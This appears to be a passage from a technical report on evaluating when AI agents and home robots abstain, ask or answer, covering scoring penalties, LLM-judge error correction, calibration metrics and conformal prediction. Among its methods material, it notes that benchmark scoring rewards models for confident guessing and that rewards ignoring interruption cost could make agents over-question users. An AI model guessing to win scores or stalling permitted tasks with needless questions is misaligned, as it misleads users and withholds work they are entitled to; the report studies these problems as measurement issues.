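For cases without pairs, the harmonic mean of the correct-answer and correct-abstention rates, used by Hasanov and colleagues, gives a similar safeguard. With rates of 72% and 60%, the selective agent scores 65.5%, while always answering and always abstaining both score zero. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) reports the two rates separately and also scores agents that always abstain, never abstain and abstain at random. Including these three agents in every results table takes almost no effort and lets readers see whether a model scores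 better than a fixed policy.

### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

The top row of the cost table, where λ is zero, shows the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. They prove that ordinary accuracy scoring creates this incentive whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. They also checked ten popular language-model benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its rubric may rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

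They conclude that adding specialised hallucination tests won't be enough. Developers choose among models largely by their scores on the main benchmarks, so a method that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy will seem to make a model worse. They propose adding announced penalties to the benchmarks that developers already use.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models. With the scoring rule stated in the prompt, the method beat the plain model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four plain models scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

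The experiment shows that a change of scoring can make a cautious method look better, but not that developers would adopt the method or that models trained under the new scoring would hallucinate less. The comparison at a penalty of 0 also differs somewhat from the others, because there the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Several papers attribute guessing at least partly to causes other than benchmark scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about benchmarks but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers. Developers train models on those ratings, so a model could learn to guess even if every benchmark gave fair credit for abstaining. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this effect of human ratings as one of three explanations, along with benchmark scoring and a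 mathematical result that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does simple arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system would never hallucinate, but few people would want to use it.

A more serious objection comes from Yona and colleagues, who suspect that models can't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, whatever the incentives. As evidence, they cite studies of factual questions that measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Most results fall between 0.70 and 0.85, compared with 0.5 for chance. Even at 0.85, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean withholding about 28% of the right answers,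 and that share drops below 5% only when AUROC is 0.95 or higher. If Yona and colleagues are right, penalties would mainly change the criterion, and models would make fewer errors but many more false abstentions.

This weakens the hope that better scoring would fix most of the problem, though it doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns what a test rewards rather than what a model can do. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging. It reports that small models can match frontier models in calibration and that, across several frontier models, higher accuracy didn't go with better calibration. This suggests that calibration is a separate skill that accuracy scores don't select for, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. But small models may have an easier task, because a model that knows nothing about a subject can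 simply decline, while one with partial knowledge has to judge each answer.

Training models to follow an announced penalty may also be difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model only one attitude to risk. An earlier method put the required confidence in the prompt, but its developers reported that the model failed to learn different behavior for different confidence levels. The 2026 paper proposes a method to overcome this.

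All of this evidence comes from text, and most of it concerns facts that a model must recall from training. The proof about scoring applies unchanged to a robot, but the evidence on discrimination may not, because to tell whether the recording shows the bathroom, the robot must check its input rather than recall a fact. Yona and colleagues limit their claim to recalled facts and exclude answers that contradict material the model was given.

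They also suggest a third option besides answering and abstaining, which is to answer but honestly express doubt. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations. An evaluator could apply this to a robot by penalizing a wrong "probably dry" less than a wrong "it's dry", provided that the robot's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones. The option is less useful for instructions, since a robot either presses the monitor's power button or doesn't. It can express doubt before it acts, but then it has to wait for a reply, which amounts to abstaining.

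## Checking the judge and the margin of error

Recall, precision and *d′* are all calculated from a count of abstentions. Agents reply in free text, so AbstainEQA and RoboAbstention use a language model, the LLM judge, to decide which replies are abstentions. The judge's mistakes can move a score by several points, and small samples add error too.

### Replies that are hard to label

"I can't tell" and "It's dry" are easy to label, but many replies fall between them. Wu and colleagues count "Probably dry" as an answer because their judge prompt includes "any candidate answer (even with low confidence, hedging, or multiple possibilities)". However, a later example in the same prompt counts a list of possibilities as an answer only if the agent commits to one. Suppose a room has three pictures, the user asks what is painted in "the picture", and the agent replies, "There's a landscape, a portrait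 and a map." This is an answer under the main rule, but under the later example it may not be one. Replies that correct a false premise, as with the "round" table that is really rectangular, cause a similar conflict.

Plans are even harder to label. Under the judge prompt that Yeke and colleagues use, "I would first check..." is an abstention, but a plan to check a cup's temperature and pick it up if it is cool is an action. The label depends on whether the plan includes a step after the check, even though the robot has no temperature sensor in either case.

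Two more of their rules can conflict. An agent counts as abstaining if it proposes something else instead of the requested task, but as acting if it proposes a workaround to complete the task. "I don't see an apple, so I'll bring the toy apple instead" fits both rules. A clarifying question inside an otherwise complete plan also counts as an abstention, although the robot might start moving before the user replies. A third label for partial or substitute responses would show how much of a score depends on such cases.

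A yes-or-no label also doesn't record why the agent abstained. Wu and colleagues report that annotators of AbstainEQA found the model's explanation matched the true cause in 67% of abstentions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% by GPT-5. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a question about the contents of a closed cabinet fits two categories. Others could mislead the user, but the judge still gives those abstentions full credit.

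### A judge that sees the reference answer

The AbstainEQA judge receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. It must decide whether the response is an abstention, but its prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether declining was justified. Mixing these two questions could bias the labels.

Two kinds of judging mistake would make the agent look better than it is. If the reference answer is "Wood" and the agent says it can't tell, the judge might label this "not an abstention" because the agent should have answered. That would hide a false abstention and raise the agent's precision. If the reference is "Sorry, I don't know", the judge might label a vague reply as an abstention, which would raise recall.

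Wu and colleagues don't report how large this effect is. An evaluator can measure it by judging the same responses with and without the reference answer. RoboAbstention's judge prompt contains no reference answer, so it avoids this problem.

### How the judges compared with people

Both teams checked their judges against human labels. Wu and colleagues collected 300 responses, 60 each from four models and a group of human participants, and had four annotators assess them. GPT-4o was the best of four candidate judges, with an accuracy of 0.92, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.85, which means it missed about one abstention in seven.

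Yeke and colleagues had four annotators label 200 responses from four planners, and all four annotators agreed on 180. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.871. The annotators settled the final labels by discussion. Measured against these labels, GPT-5.4 Mini had an accuracy of 97.5%, a recall of 0.962 and a precision of 0.944.

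The counts in the table follow from these figures. Those for AbstainEQA are approximate and assume that GPT-4o judged all 300 responses.

| | AbstainEQA (GPT-4o) | RoboAbstention (GPT-5.4 Mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions, according to people | About 123 | 53 |
| Of these, labeled as abstentions by the judge | About 105 | 51 |
| Answers or actions, according to people | About 177 | 147 |
| Of these, labeled as abstentions by the judge | About 6 | 3 |
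| Sensitivity (the judge's recall) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | About 0.97 | 0.98 |

*Specificity* is the share of answers or actions that the judge correctly labels as not abstaining. It matters most for agents that rarely abstain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another candidate judge for RoboAbstention, identified all 53 abstentions but mislabeled 12 of the 147 actions as abstentions. For a planner that abstains on 10% of instructions, Sonnet's labels would put the abstention rate at about 17%, while GPT-5.4 Mini's would put it at about 11.5%.

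GPT-5.4 Mini made five mistakes and the runner-up, GPT-5.4 Nano, made eight. That difference could easily be due to chance, and choosing the best of four judges on the same 200 responses makes the winner look slightly better than it is. A fresh sample would give a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

The judge that marks answers for correctness also needs to be checked. GPT-4o's marks on AbstainEQA had a rank correlation of 0.89 with human marks, about the same as between human annotators. But a judge can be uniformly too generous and still have a high rank correlation. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges are biased against hedged wording, whereas hedging barely changed the accuracy of human judges (87.3% and 87.0%). An agent that answers "I think it's oak" may therefore get a lower mark than one that answers "It's oak".

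### Correcting the score

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, a standard formula can correct the observed abstention rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The judge's count has two parts, the true abstentions it catches and the answers it mislabels:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

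Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Neither benchmark has published corrected scores, so the corrections here are this report's own calculations. The highest abstention recall in AbstainEQA's main comparison is 42.79%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula gives (0.428 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1), or roughly 48%, which means the model declines to answer in about 48 of 100 abstention cases. The judge correctly labels about 41 of these as abstentions and mislabels one or two of the 52 answers as abstentions, which adds up to roughly the reported 43.

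Correcting for the judge's errors changes RoboAbstention's highest score, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, only from 39.0% to 39.2%. The change is small partly because the judge is better, and partly because the score is near the level, about 35%, where the judge's two kinds of mistakes cancel out. Lower scores change more. Qwen 3.5 27B falls from 9.2% to about 7.6%, because mislabeled actions make up a larger share of its apparent abstentions.

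The corrected rates are uncertain because the sensitivity and specificity are estimated from small samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval is about ±5 points, compared with ±2.4 points for the raw score. More than half of the variance comes from having only about 123 human-labeled abstentions. Labeling more responses would therefore improve the estimate more than adding test questions.

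### When the judge treats models differently

These corrections assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. AbstainEQA's results contradict this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a recall of 1.04%, or 17 of 1,636 cases. A judge that mislabels 3% of answers would have labeled about 50 answers as abstentions even if Claude never abstained, and the formula gives Claude an impossible true rate of −2.5%.

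If the judge missed 15% of all abstentions, measured recall could not exceed 85%, yet the exploring agent with the detailed abstention prompt scored 99.46%. That prompt instructs the agent to mark its reply "ABSTAIN", which makes an abstention hard to miss. Prompting may therefore raise measured recall just by making abstentions easier to label. This can explain only a small part of the gain, since correcting the unprompted scores for missed abstentions changes them by a few points.

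A judge can also create a false ranking if its error rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents both abstain on 40% of cases. If the judge detects 85% of one agent's abstentions and 95% of the other's, and mislabels 3% of each agent's answers as abstentions, it will report abstention rates of 35.8% and 39.8%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a more extreme case on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models widened this false gap to 33 points. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a small value magnifies any mistake. That value was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, on whose responses the judge was barely better than chance. It is about 0.82 for AbstainEQA's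 judge and 0.94 for RoboAbstention's, so a reversal that large is unlikely, but a gap of a few points is still unreliable.

A more reliable approach is to have people label some responses from each agent. Suppose they find 45 abstentions in 100 responses, while the judge finds 40 in the same 100 and reports 43% on the whole test. A simple estimate adds the difference between the judge's two rates to the human rate, giving 45 + 3, or 48%. Fiedler tested a refined version, PPI++, that scales the adjustment to reduce its variance. On the biology questions, the judge was so poor that no correction fully fixed its errors. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

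AbstainEQA's 300 validation responses include none from Claude, Gemini or GPT-5, so the judge's error rates on the strongest models it scored are unknown. The judge, GPT-4o, also scores its own answers, as does GPT-5.4 Mini in RoboAbstention, and either may treat its own wording differently from that of other models.

### Small categories

Sampling error would remain even with a perfect judge. The usual 95% interval for a percentage relies on a normal approximation, which fails in small samples. If an agent abstains on 0 of 50 cases, that interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is exactly 0%. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and has some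 width even when the observed rate is 0% or 100%.

The rates below, for RoboAbstention's 50 physically infeasible instructions, come from Yeke and colleagues, and the Wilson intervals are the author's arithmetic.

| Planner | Abstentions out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2% | 0.4% to 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
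| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

The results in this category are enough to show that Gemini 2.5 Flash abstains more often than GPT-5.4, but not to rank GPT-5.4 reliably against Qwen. GPT-5.4's single abstention might be a labeling mistake, since a judge that mislabels 2% of actions would make about one error in 50.

When two agents face the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing two separate percentages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that agents tend to find the same questions easy or hard, which means that much of the variation between questions cancels out.

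### Paraphrases, shared scenes and repeated runs

AbstainEQA expands 1,636 abstention cases into 8,180 items by using five paraphrases per question. The headline recall scores apparently use only the original questions, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of totals that add up to almost exactly 1,636. An evaluator who scores all the paraphrases has to account for their similarity, because an agent that misses one will probably miss the others.

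The *design effect* measures how much this similarity inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of versions of each item and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five paraphrases and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2. The 8,180 responses then carry about as much information as 1,950 independent ones, and the true standard error is about twice the naive one. Miller found a similar increase on mathematics questions that were each translated into several languages. Grouping the translations of each question raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

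Questions about the same scene need similar treatment. RoboAbstention averages almost five instructions per image, so one cluttered photograph can affect several results. A simple remedy is to estimate the interval by resampling whole groups of responses instead of single ones, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Grouping by scene also keeps all paraphrases of a question together.

Agents may also respond differently to a repeated request. Yeke and colleagues ran 100 instructions ten times on each planner and found that every planner's responses varied, GPT-5.4's the least and Llama 4 Maverick's the most. Wu and colleagues report Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall on AbstainEQA as 42.79% in one table and 44.13% in another. They don't explain the difference, but two runs of the same model could produce it.

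Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example by Miller, four runs halve the variance, but even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output) just to steady the scores, because that changes the behavior being tested.

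The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, can also label the same response differently when asked again. When it labeled 50 responses ten times each, mean agreement was 99%, and 48 responses received the same label every time. Random labeling noise is therefore a minor concern, but this test would not detect a judge that always mislabels a certain kind of search plan.

### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge an abstention score:

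- the judge model and its full prompt, including the rules for hedged guesses, corrected premises, substitutes and search plans, and whether it sees the reference answer
- how many responses people labeled, which agents produced them and how well the annotators agreed
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each agent, with intervals
- the raw and corrected abstention rates, with the correction method
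- an interval for each category, with the number of original questions and scenes behind it
- the number of runs and the temperature
- case-by-case differences for any two agents that the evaluator ranks

If the judge's error rates differ clearly between two agents, the evaluator should weaken or drop the claim that one is better, rather than pick the correction that gives the clearest winner.

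## Setting a confidence threshold for answering, asking or stopping

A home robot glimpses the stove from the kitchen doorway, and the user asks whether the stove is off. The robot could answer, ask a question, go closer or say that it can't tell. To choose well, it needs both an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right and a cutoff that reflects how bad each mistake would be.

### Where the estimate comes from

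A VLM writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the stove question has the options A ("on") and B ("off"), the probability of the token "B" measures the model's confidence that the stove is off. This measure works less well for free text, because a long sentence has a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning. KnowNo, a planning system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoids the problem by having a language model write several candidate plans and then choose one by letter.

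Some companies don't give users access to token probabilities. A developer can instead prompt the model for its confidence as a percentage, as in "I'm 80% sure that the stove is off."

A third method is to put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. This can take much more computation and doesn't always help. In *CPNAV*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing a robot's direction when it searches a simulated home for an object. Repeated queries used almost nine times as many tokens as the same method with single queries, and the robot found the object less often (66.5% of episodes, against 71.0%). A robot also can't repeat a physical task to see whether the attempts agree, since the first attempt may break an object needed for the next.

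### Expected calibration error

To measure how far an agent is from perfect calibration, an evaluator sorts its answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 55% | 14 (70%) | 15 points |
| Middle | 30 | 75% | 21 (70%) | 5 points |
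| High | 50 | 95% | 40 (80%) | 15 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15, or 12 points, usually written as 0.12. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence would be 81% and the accuracy 75%, so the ECE would be only 0.06. It would be lower because the agent is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the other two, and these errors partly cancel out when the bins are merged. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins.

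In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured agents' stated confidence on 30 tasks in the video game Minecraft, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond, and ran each task five times. The table compares a plain request for confidence with a prompt to reason step by step first. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates successes from failures (0.5 is chance).

| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, step by step | AUROC, plain | AUROC, step by step |
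|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| STEVE | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| MineLLM | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

With the plain prompt, MineLLM's confidence was off by about 49 points and barely distinguished success from failure. Step-by-step reasoning helped all three models. The agents were also asked to sample alternative actions, reinterpret the scene and consider hypothetical situations. With the plain prompt, these steps together brought GPT-4V to an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as step-by-step reasoning alone.

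Thirty tasks is a small sample, and GPT-4V dates from 2023. The scores also average an agent's confidence over every step of an episode, including steps after things have started to go wrong. An agent deciding whether to attempt a task doesn't have that information yet.

### Confidence in motor commands

Many VLAs can't state a confidence in words, but some of them produce their motor commands as tokens with probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the token probabilities in a robot's first command and used the result as its confidence that the whole task would succeed. They tested four models, plus two compressed versions of one of them, on sets of tasks from the LIBERO simulator. They ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set.

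ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. But a model can have a low ECE even if it gives nearly the same confidence every time, so the study also reports the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. For comparison, the last column shows *s*(1 − *s*), the Brier score of a robot that ignores the scene and always states the average success rate *s*.

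| Model and task set | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, LIBERO-Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The constant forecast scores better in all 22 combinations. A developer could therefore predict outcomes better from the average success rate in earlier trials alone than from the raw confidence of any of these models. The confidence may still be useful, because it may rank risky trials below safe ones, and rescaling could correct its level.

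Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections. In the first, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each instruction 20 ways and averaged the VLA's confidence over the rewordings. On LIBERO-Spatial, this lowered OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053. The Brier score improved less, from 0.150 to 0.145, and was still worse than the constant forecast's 0.142. In the second, they rescaled the confidence separately for each part of the movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. This lowered ECE by up to almost 20% compared with using one rescaling for the whole movement.

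Waiting also improved calibration until about halfway through a task, after which it levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed attempt, a robot may be very sure of its next movement even if it has already knocked over a bottle.

To show how a robot might use this, Zollo and Zemel replayed attempts to put a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot if it was near an object and its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one episode, the rule would have stopped the robot before it touched the bottle, which it later knocked over. In another, the rule would have interrupted a successful grasp. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the rule would help.

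All of the LIBERO tasks are feasible, so a failure means that the robot missed or dropped something. Abstention cases would be needed to test whether its confidence would fall if an object the task requires, such as a bottle, were missing.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and an abstention costs *a* points. The agent's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering earns, on average,

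*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

while abstaining earns −*a*. The agent should answer if *p*(1 + λ) − λ is greater than −*a*, which gives

*p* > (λ − *a*)/(1 + λ)

If abstaining carries no penalty, the threshold reduces to Kalai and colleagues' λ/(1 + λ), or 75% for λ = 3. A 0.2-point penalty for abstaining lowers it to 70%. If the penalty for abstaining is as large as the penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the agent should always answer.

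The formula works only if *p* is accurate. For the agent with three bins, the threshold is 90% if λ is 9 and abstaining scores 0. If the high bin contains all of the answers above 90%, the agent gives those 50 answers, gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and scores 40 − 90 = −50 points, which is worse than abstaining every time. The threshold was correct for this scoring, but the answers with 95% confidence were right only 80% of the time.

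*Platt scaling* can correct this kind of error. The developer runs the agent on a separate set of examples and fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into the observed success rate, so that 95% might become 80%. But the curve normally keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't improve discrimination.

An exploring agent's confidence should also rise when it sees the stove and stay the same when it sees another hallway. In text-only tests of medical diagnosis and factual questions, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models the same question with different subsets of the evidence. They measured how often a model answered correctly from each subset, then trained its probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more information" to match that rate. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require three Wikipedia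 paragraphs, the training lowered the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.092 and raised AUROC from 0.738 to 0.830. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score only to 0.123 and left AUROC unchanged. A robotics team could run the same experiment by removing the kitchen frames from some recordings.

### When the agent can ask

Asking a question is often better than abstaining, because the user may be able to supply what is missing. Suppose that asking costs *k* points for the interruption and the user's reply always leads to a right answer. Asking then earns 1 − *k*, so the agent should answer without asking only if

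*p* > 1 − *k*/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3 and *k* = 0.2, this threshold is 95%, compared with 70% for an agent that can only answer or abstain, with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining. An agent that can ask a helpful user should therefore answer on its own less often.

But users can't always help. If the user's reply resolves the uncertainty with probability *r* and the agent otherwise abstains, asking is better than abstaining when *r* is greater than *k*/(1 + *a*), or about 17% with the same values. *r* is well above this threshold for "Which pillow?" but below it for a question about the bathroom floor.

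The formula also suggests one way training could cause the over-questioning that Wu and colleagues mention. If the reward leaves out the cost of interrupting (*k* = 0), the threshold rises to 100% and the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt. Evaluators should report the share of answerable cases on which an agent asks, just as they report its false abstention rate, because otherwise an agent that checks every instruction with the user will appear to perform very well.

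The type of question matters too. Zollo and Zemel mention a 2026 method by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy in which a robot acts, asks a question in words, or requests help with the movement itself, depending on whether it is unsure what the user wants or how to do it. For example, if a robot keeps dropping a cup, asking which cup the user meant won't help.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require a model's confidence to be calibrated. It uses labeled examples to find a cutoff, then keeps every option that passes, so that the options kept include the right one at a chosen rate. With 100 calibration examples and a 10% error target, it works as follows:

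1. For each example, take the probability that the model gives to the right option and subtract it from 1. The result is the *nonconformity score*. If the model gives the right option 70%, the score is 0.30.
2. Sort the 100 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 101 (the number of examples plus one) by 0.9 and round up. This gives 91, so take the 91st smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new request, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

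In an example from KnowNo, a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55%, the metal bowl 35% and everything else less than 20%, the prediction set contains both bowls.

The method takes the 91st score instead of the 90th because the new request also has a score. If the request comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 91/101 chance, or 90.1%, of being among the lowest 91. Using the 90th score would give only 89.1%. These probabilities don't depend on the quality of the model, although a poor model will tend to produce larger sets.

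The set is guaranteed to contain the right option with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over random draws of both the calibration examples and the new request. For any particular set of 100 examples, the true rate could be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points across such sets. KnowNo uses 400 examples and a stricter cutoff, chosen to give a 99% chance of drawing a calibration set that meets the target.

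The guarantee is also an average over requests. If a fifth of requests are hard, a robot could include the right option in 99% of the easy ones and 54% of the hard ones and still reach 90% overall.

### When to ask and when to stop looking

KnowNo uses the size of the set to decide whether to ask. The language model writes four candidate plans, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". If one plan remains after the cutoff, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks one or stops the robot if none is right. If the person picks "not listed", they also supply the right action.

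If the person always chooses correctly, the robot fails only when the set leaves out the right option, so the guarantee about sets is also a guarantee about completed tasks. A robot that asked before every action would meet this guarantee too, so a good system is one that meets it with little help. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

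*Explore until Confident*, by Ren and colleagues, uses the same idea to decide when a robot should stop looking. Each question has four possible answers. As the robot moves, a VLM assigns probabilities to the answers from the current view and judges how relevant the view is to the question. The robot removes answers from its set and stops when one remains. Asked whether the dishwasher is open, it stops at step 16, when it can see the open door.

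For tasks with several steps, KnowNo treats each whole sequence as one example and scores it by its weakest step, so the 10% error target applies to the entire task. A separate 10% target at each step would let the errors accumulate. If each of 16 views had an independent 10% chance of removing the right answer, the chance of losing it at least once would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

Other systems stop without such a guarantee. *EfficientEQA* (2024) has the robot stop when a frame stands out from all earlier frames. *Beyond the Destination* (2025) prompts the model to decide whether to end its search. Its prompts also include the instruction "Avoid stating uncertainty about answering a question", which would suppress the reply that an abstention test is meant to detect.

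### When the new home differs

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration examples and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities. A developer breaks this condition by calibrating a robot in tidy simulated apartments and selling it to people with cluttered houses, or by collecting instructions from engineers when the users will be elderly people who phrase requests more vaguely. The robot will still produce sets of options in the new home, but nobody can know how often they contain the right one without labeling some cases there.

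A subtler problem is that views from one trip through a house aren't independent, because they show the same rooms. In *CommCP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to filter messages between robots that search a house together. They argue that their samples are independent, partly because each robot judges objects from its current view without considering earlier frames. But if the model misjudges an unusual kitchen in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, even if it ignores the earlier frame.

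The calibration data come from 20 simulated scenes. If whole scenes are the independent units, 20 is barely enough for a 5% error target, because the cutoff would be the score ranked 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, rounded up to 20. That would be the worst score, so one unusual scene could determine the cutoff.

### Questions with no answer

*Explore until Confident* assumes that each question has a correct answer among its four options, so its guarantee doesn't apply when none of them is correct. Suppose a user asks what the teddy bear on the bed is made of, with cotton, wool, plastic and wood as options, but there is no teddy bear. No set of these options contains a right answer, and the robot might settle on "cotton" or run out of steps. Either way, the user wouldn't learn that the bear is missing.

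KnowNo's "not listed" option helps when the model fails to suggest a good plan, but not when the task is impossible, because the person then has no right action to supply.

A developer could add the option "this can't be answered" and include abstention cases in the calibration set. But if those cases make up only 10% of the examples, the method could leave out the new option every time and still meet a 90% target. The developer should therefore calculate a separate cutoff for this option from abstention cases alone. *CommCP* similarly calibrates "this is the target object" and "this object is probably near the target" separately.

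The agent also needs a rule for mixed sets. If both "off" and "this can't be answered" remain in the set for the stove question, a robot that can move should go closer to the stove, while an agent that has only a fixed recording should abstain.

### Calibrating the search

*Prune-Then-Plan* (Frahm, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses calibration to choose where a robot looks, which affects how often the robot finds the evidence it needs. The method is meant to keep robots from wasting steps going back and forth when the direction a VLM ranks highest keeps changing. Annotators labeled about 5,500 possible directions as worth exploring or not. At each step, the method drops directions whose scores look typical of those labeled not worth exploring, and the robot takes the nearest one that remains.

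On 184 OpenEQA questions, the method had an answer score of 34.3, compared with 29.2 for 3D-Mem, the system it builds on. The gain was smaller on 1,787 questions from EXPRESS-Bench, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond the Destination*, where the score rose from 37.8 to 39.5. The method borrows a statistical test with an error rate, but Frahm and colleagues set that rate to 0.5 because it worked best in tuning, and they don't claim it as a guarantee.

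The robot also can't use the calibration to decide when to give up. The calibration scores each direction relative to the best one at that step, and the pool of bad examples leaves out every top-scoring direction. The top direction therefore always remains an option, even if every route leads to a dead end.

*CPNAV* does offer a guarantee. A VLM scores possible directions while the robot searches for an object such as a chair or a bed. In each of 500 simulated calibration episodes, the team found the successful path whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score, and used that step for calibration. The resulting cutoff removes only directions that score below 0.06. If no forward direction passes, the robot backtracks.

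| Test | Episodes | Found the object, uncalibrated | Found the object, CPNAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D (simulated) | 200 | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| MP3D (simulated) | 200 | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Two real apartments | 24 | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The result in real apartments was 20 successes against 16, a difference that could easily be chance. In simulation, Chen and colleagues permitted a 30% risk of failure, which guarantees a success rate of at least 70%, lower than the 81.0% the robot achieved on HM3D without calibration. For the real apartments, they permitted a 45% risk and calibrated in simulation, so the guarantee also depends on the simulated homes being representative of real ones.

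Even then, the guarantee holds only if the robot moves reliably, has enough steps and considers directions that include a path to the object. If a user sends the robot to find a piano in a house without one, the guarantee doesn't apply. The robot will search until it runs out of steps or untried directions, and the method has no separate output for reporting that the house has no piano.

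## Scoring agents that search and act

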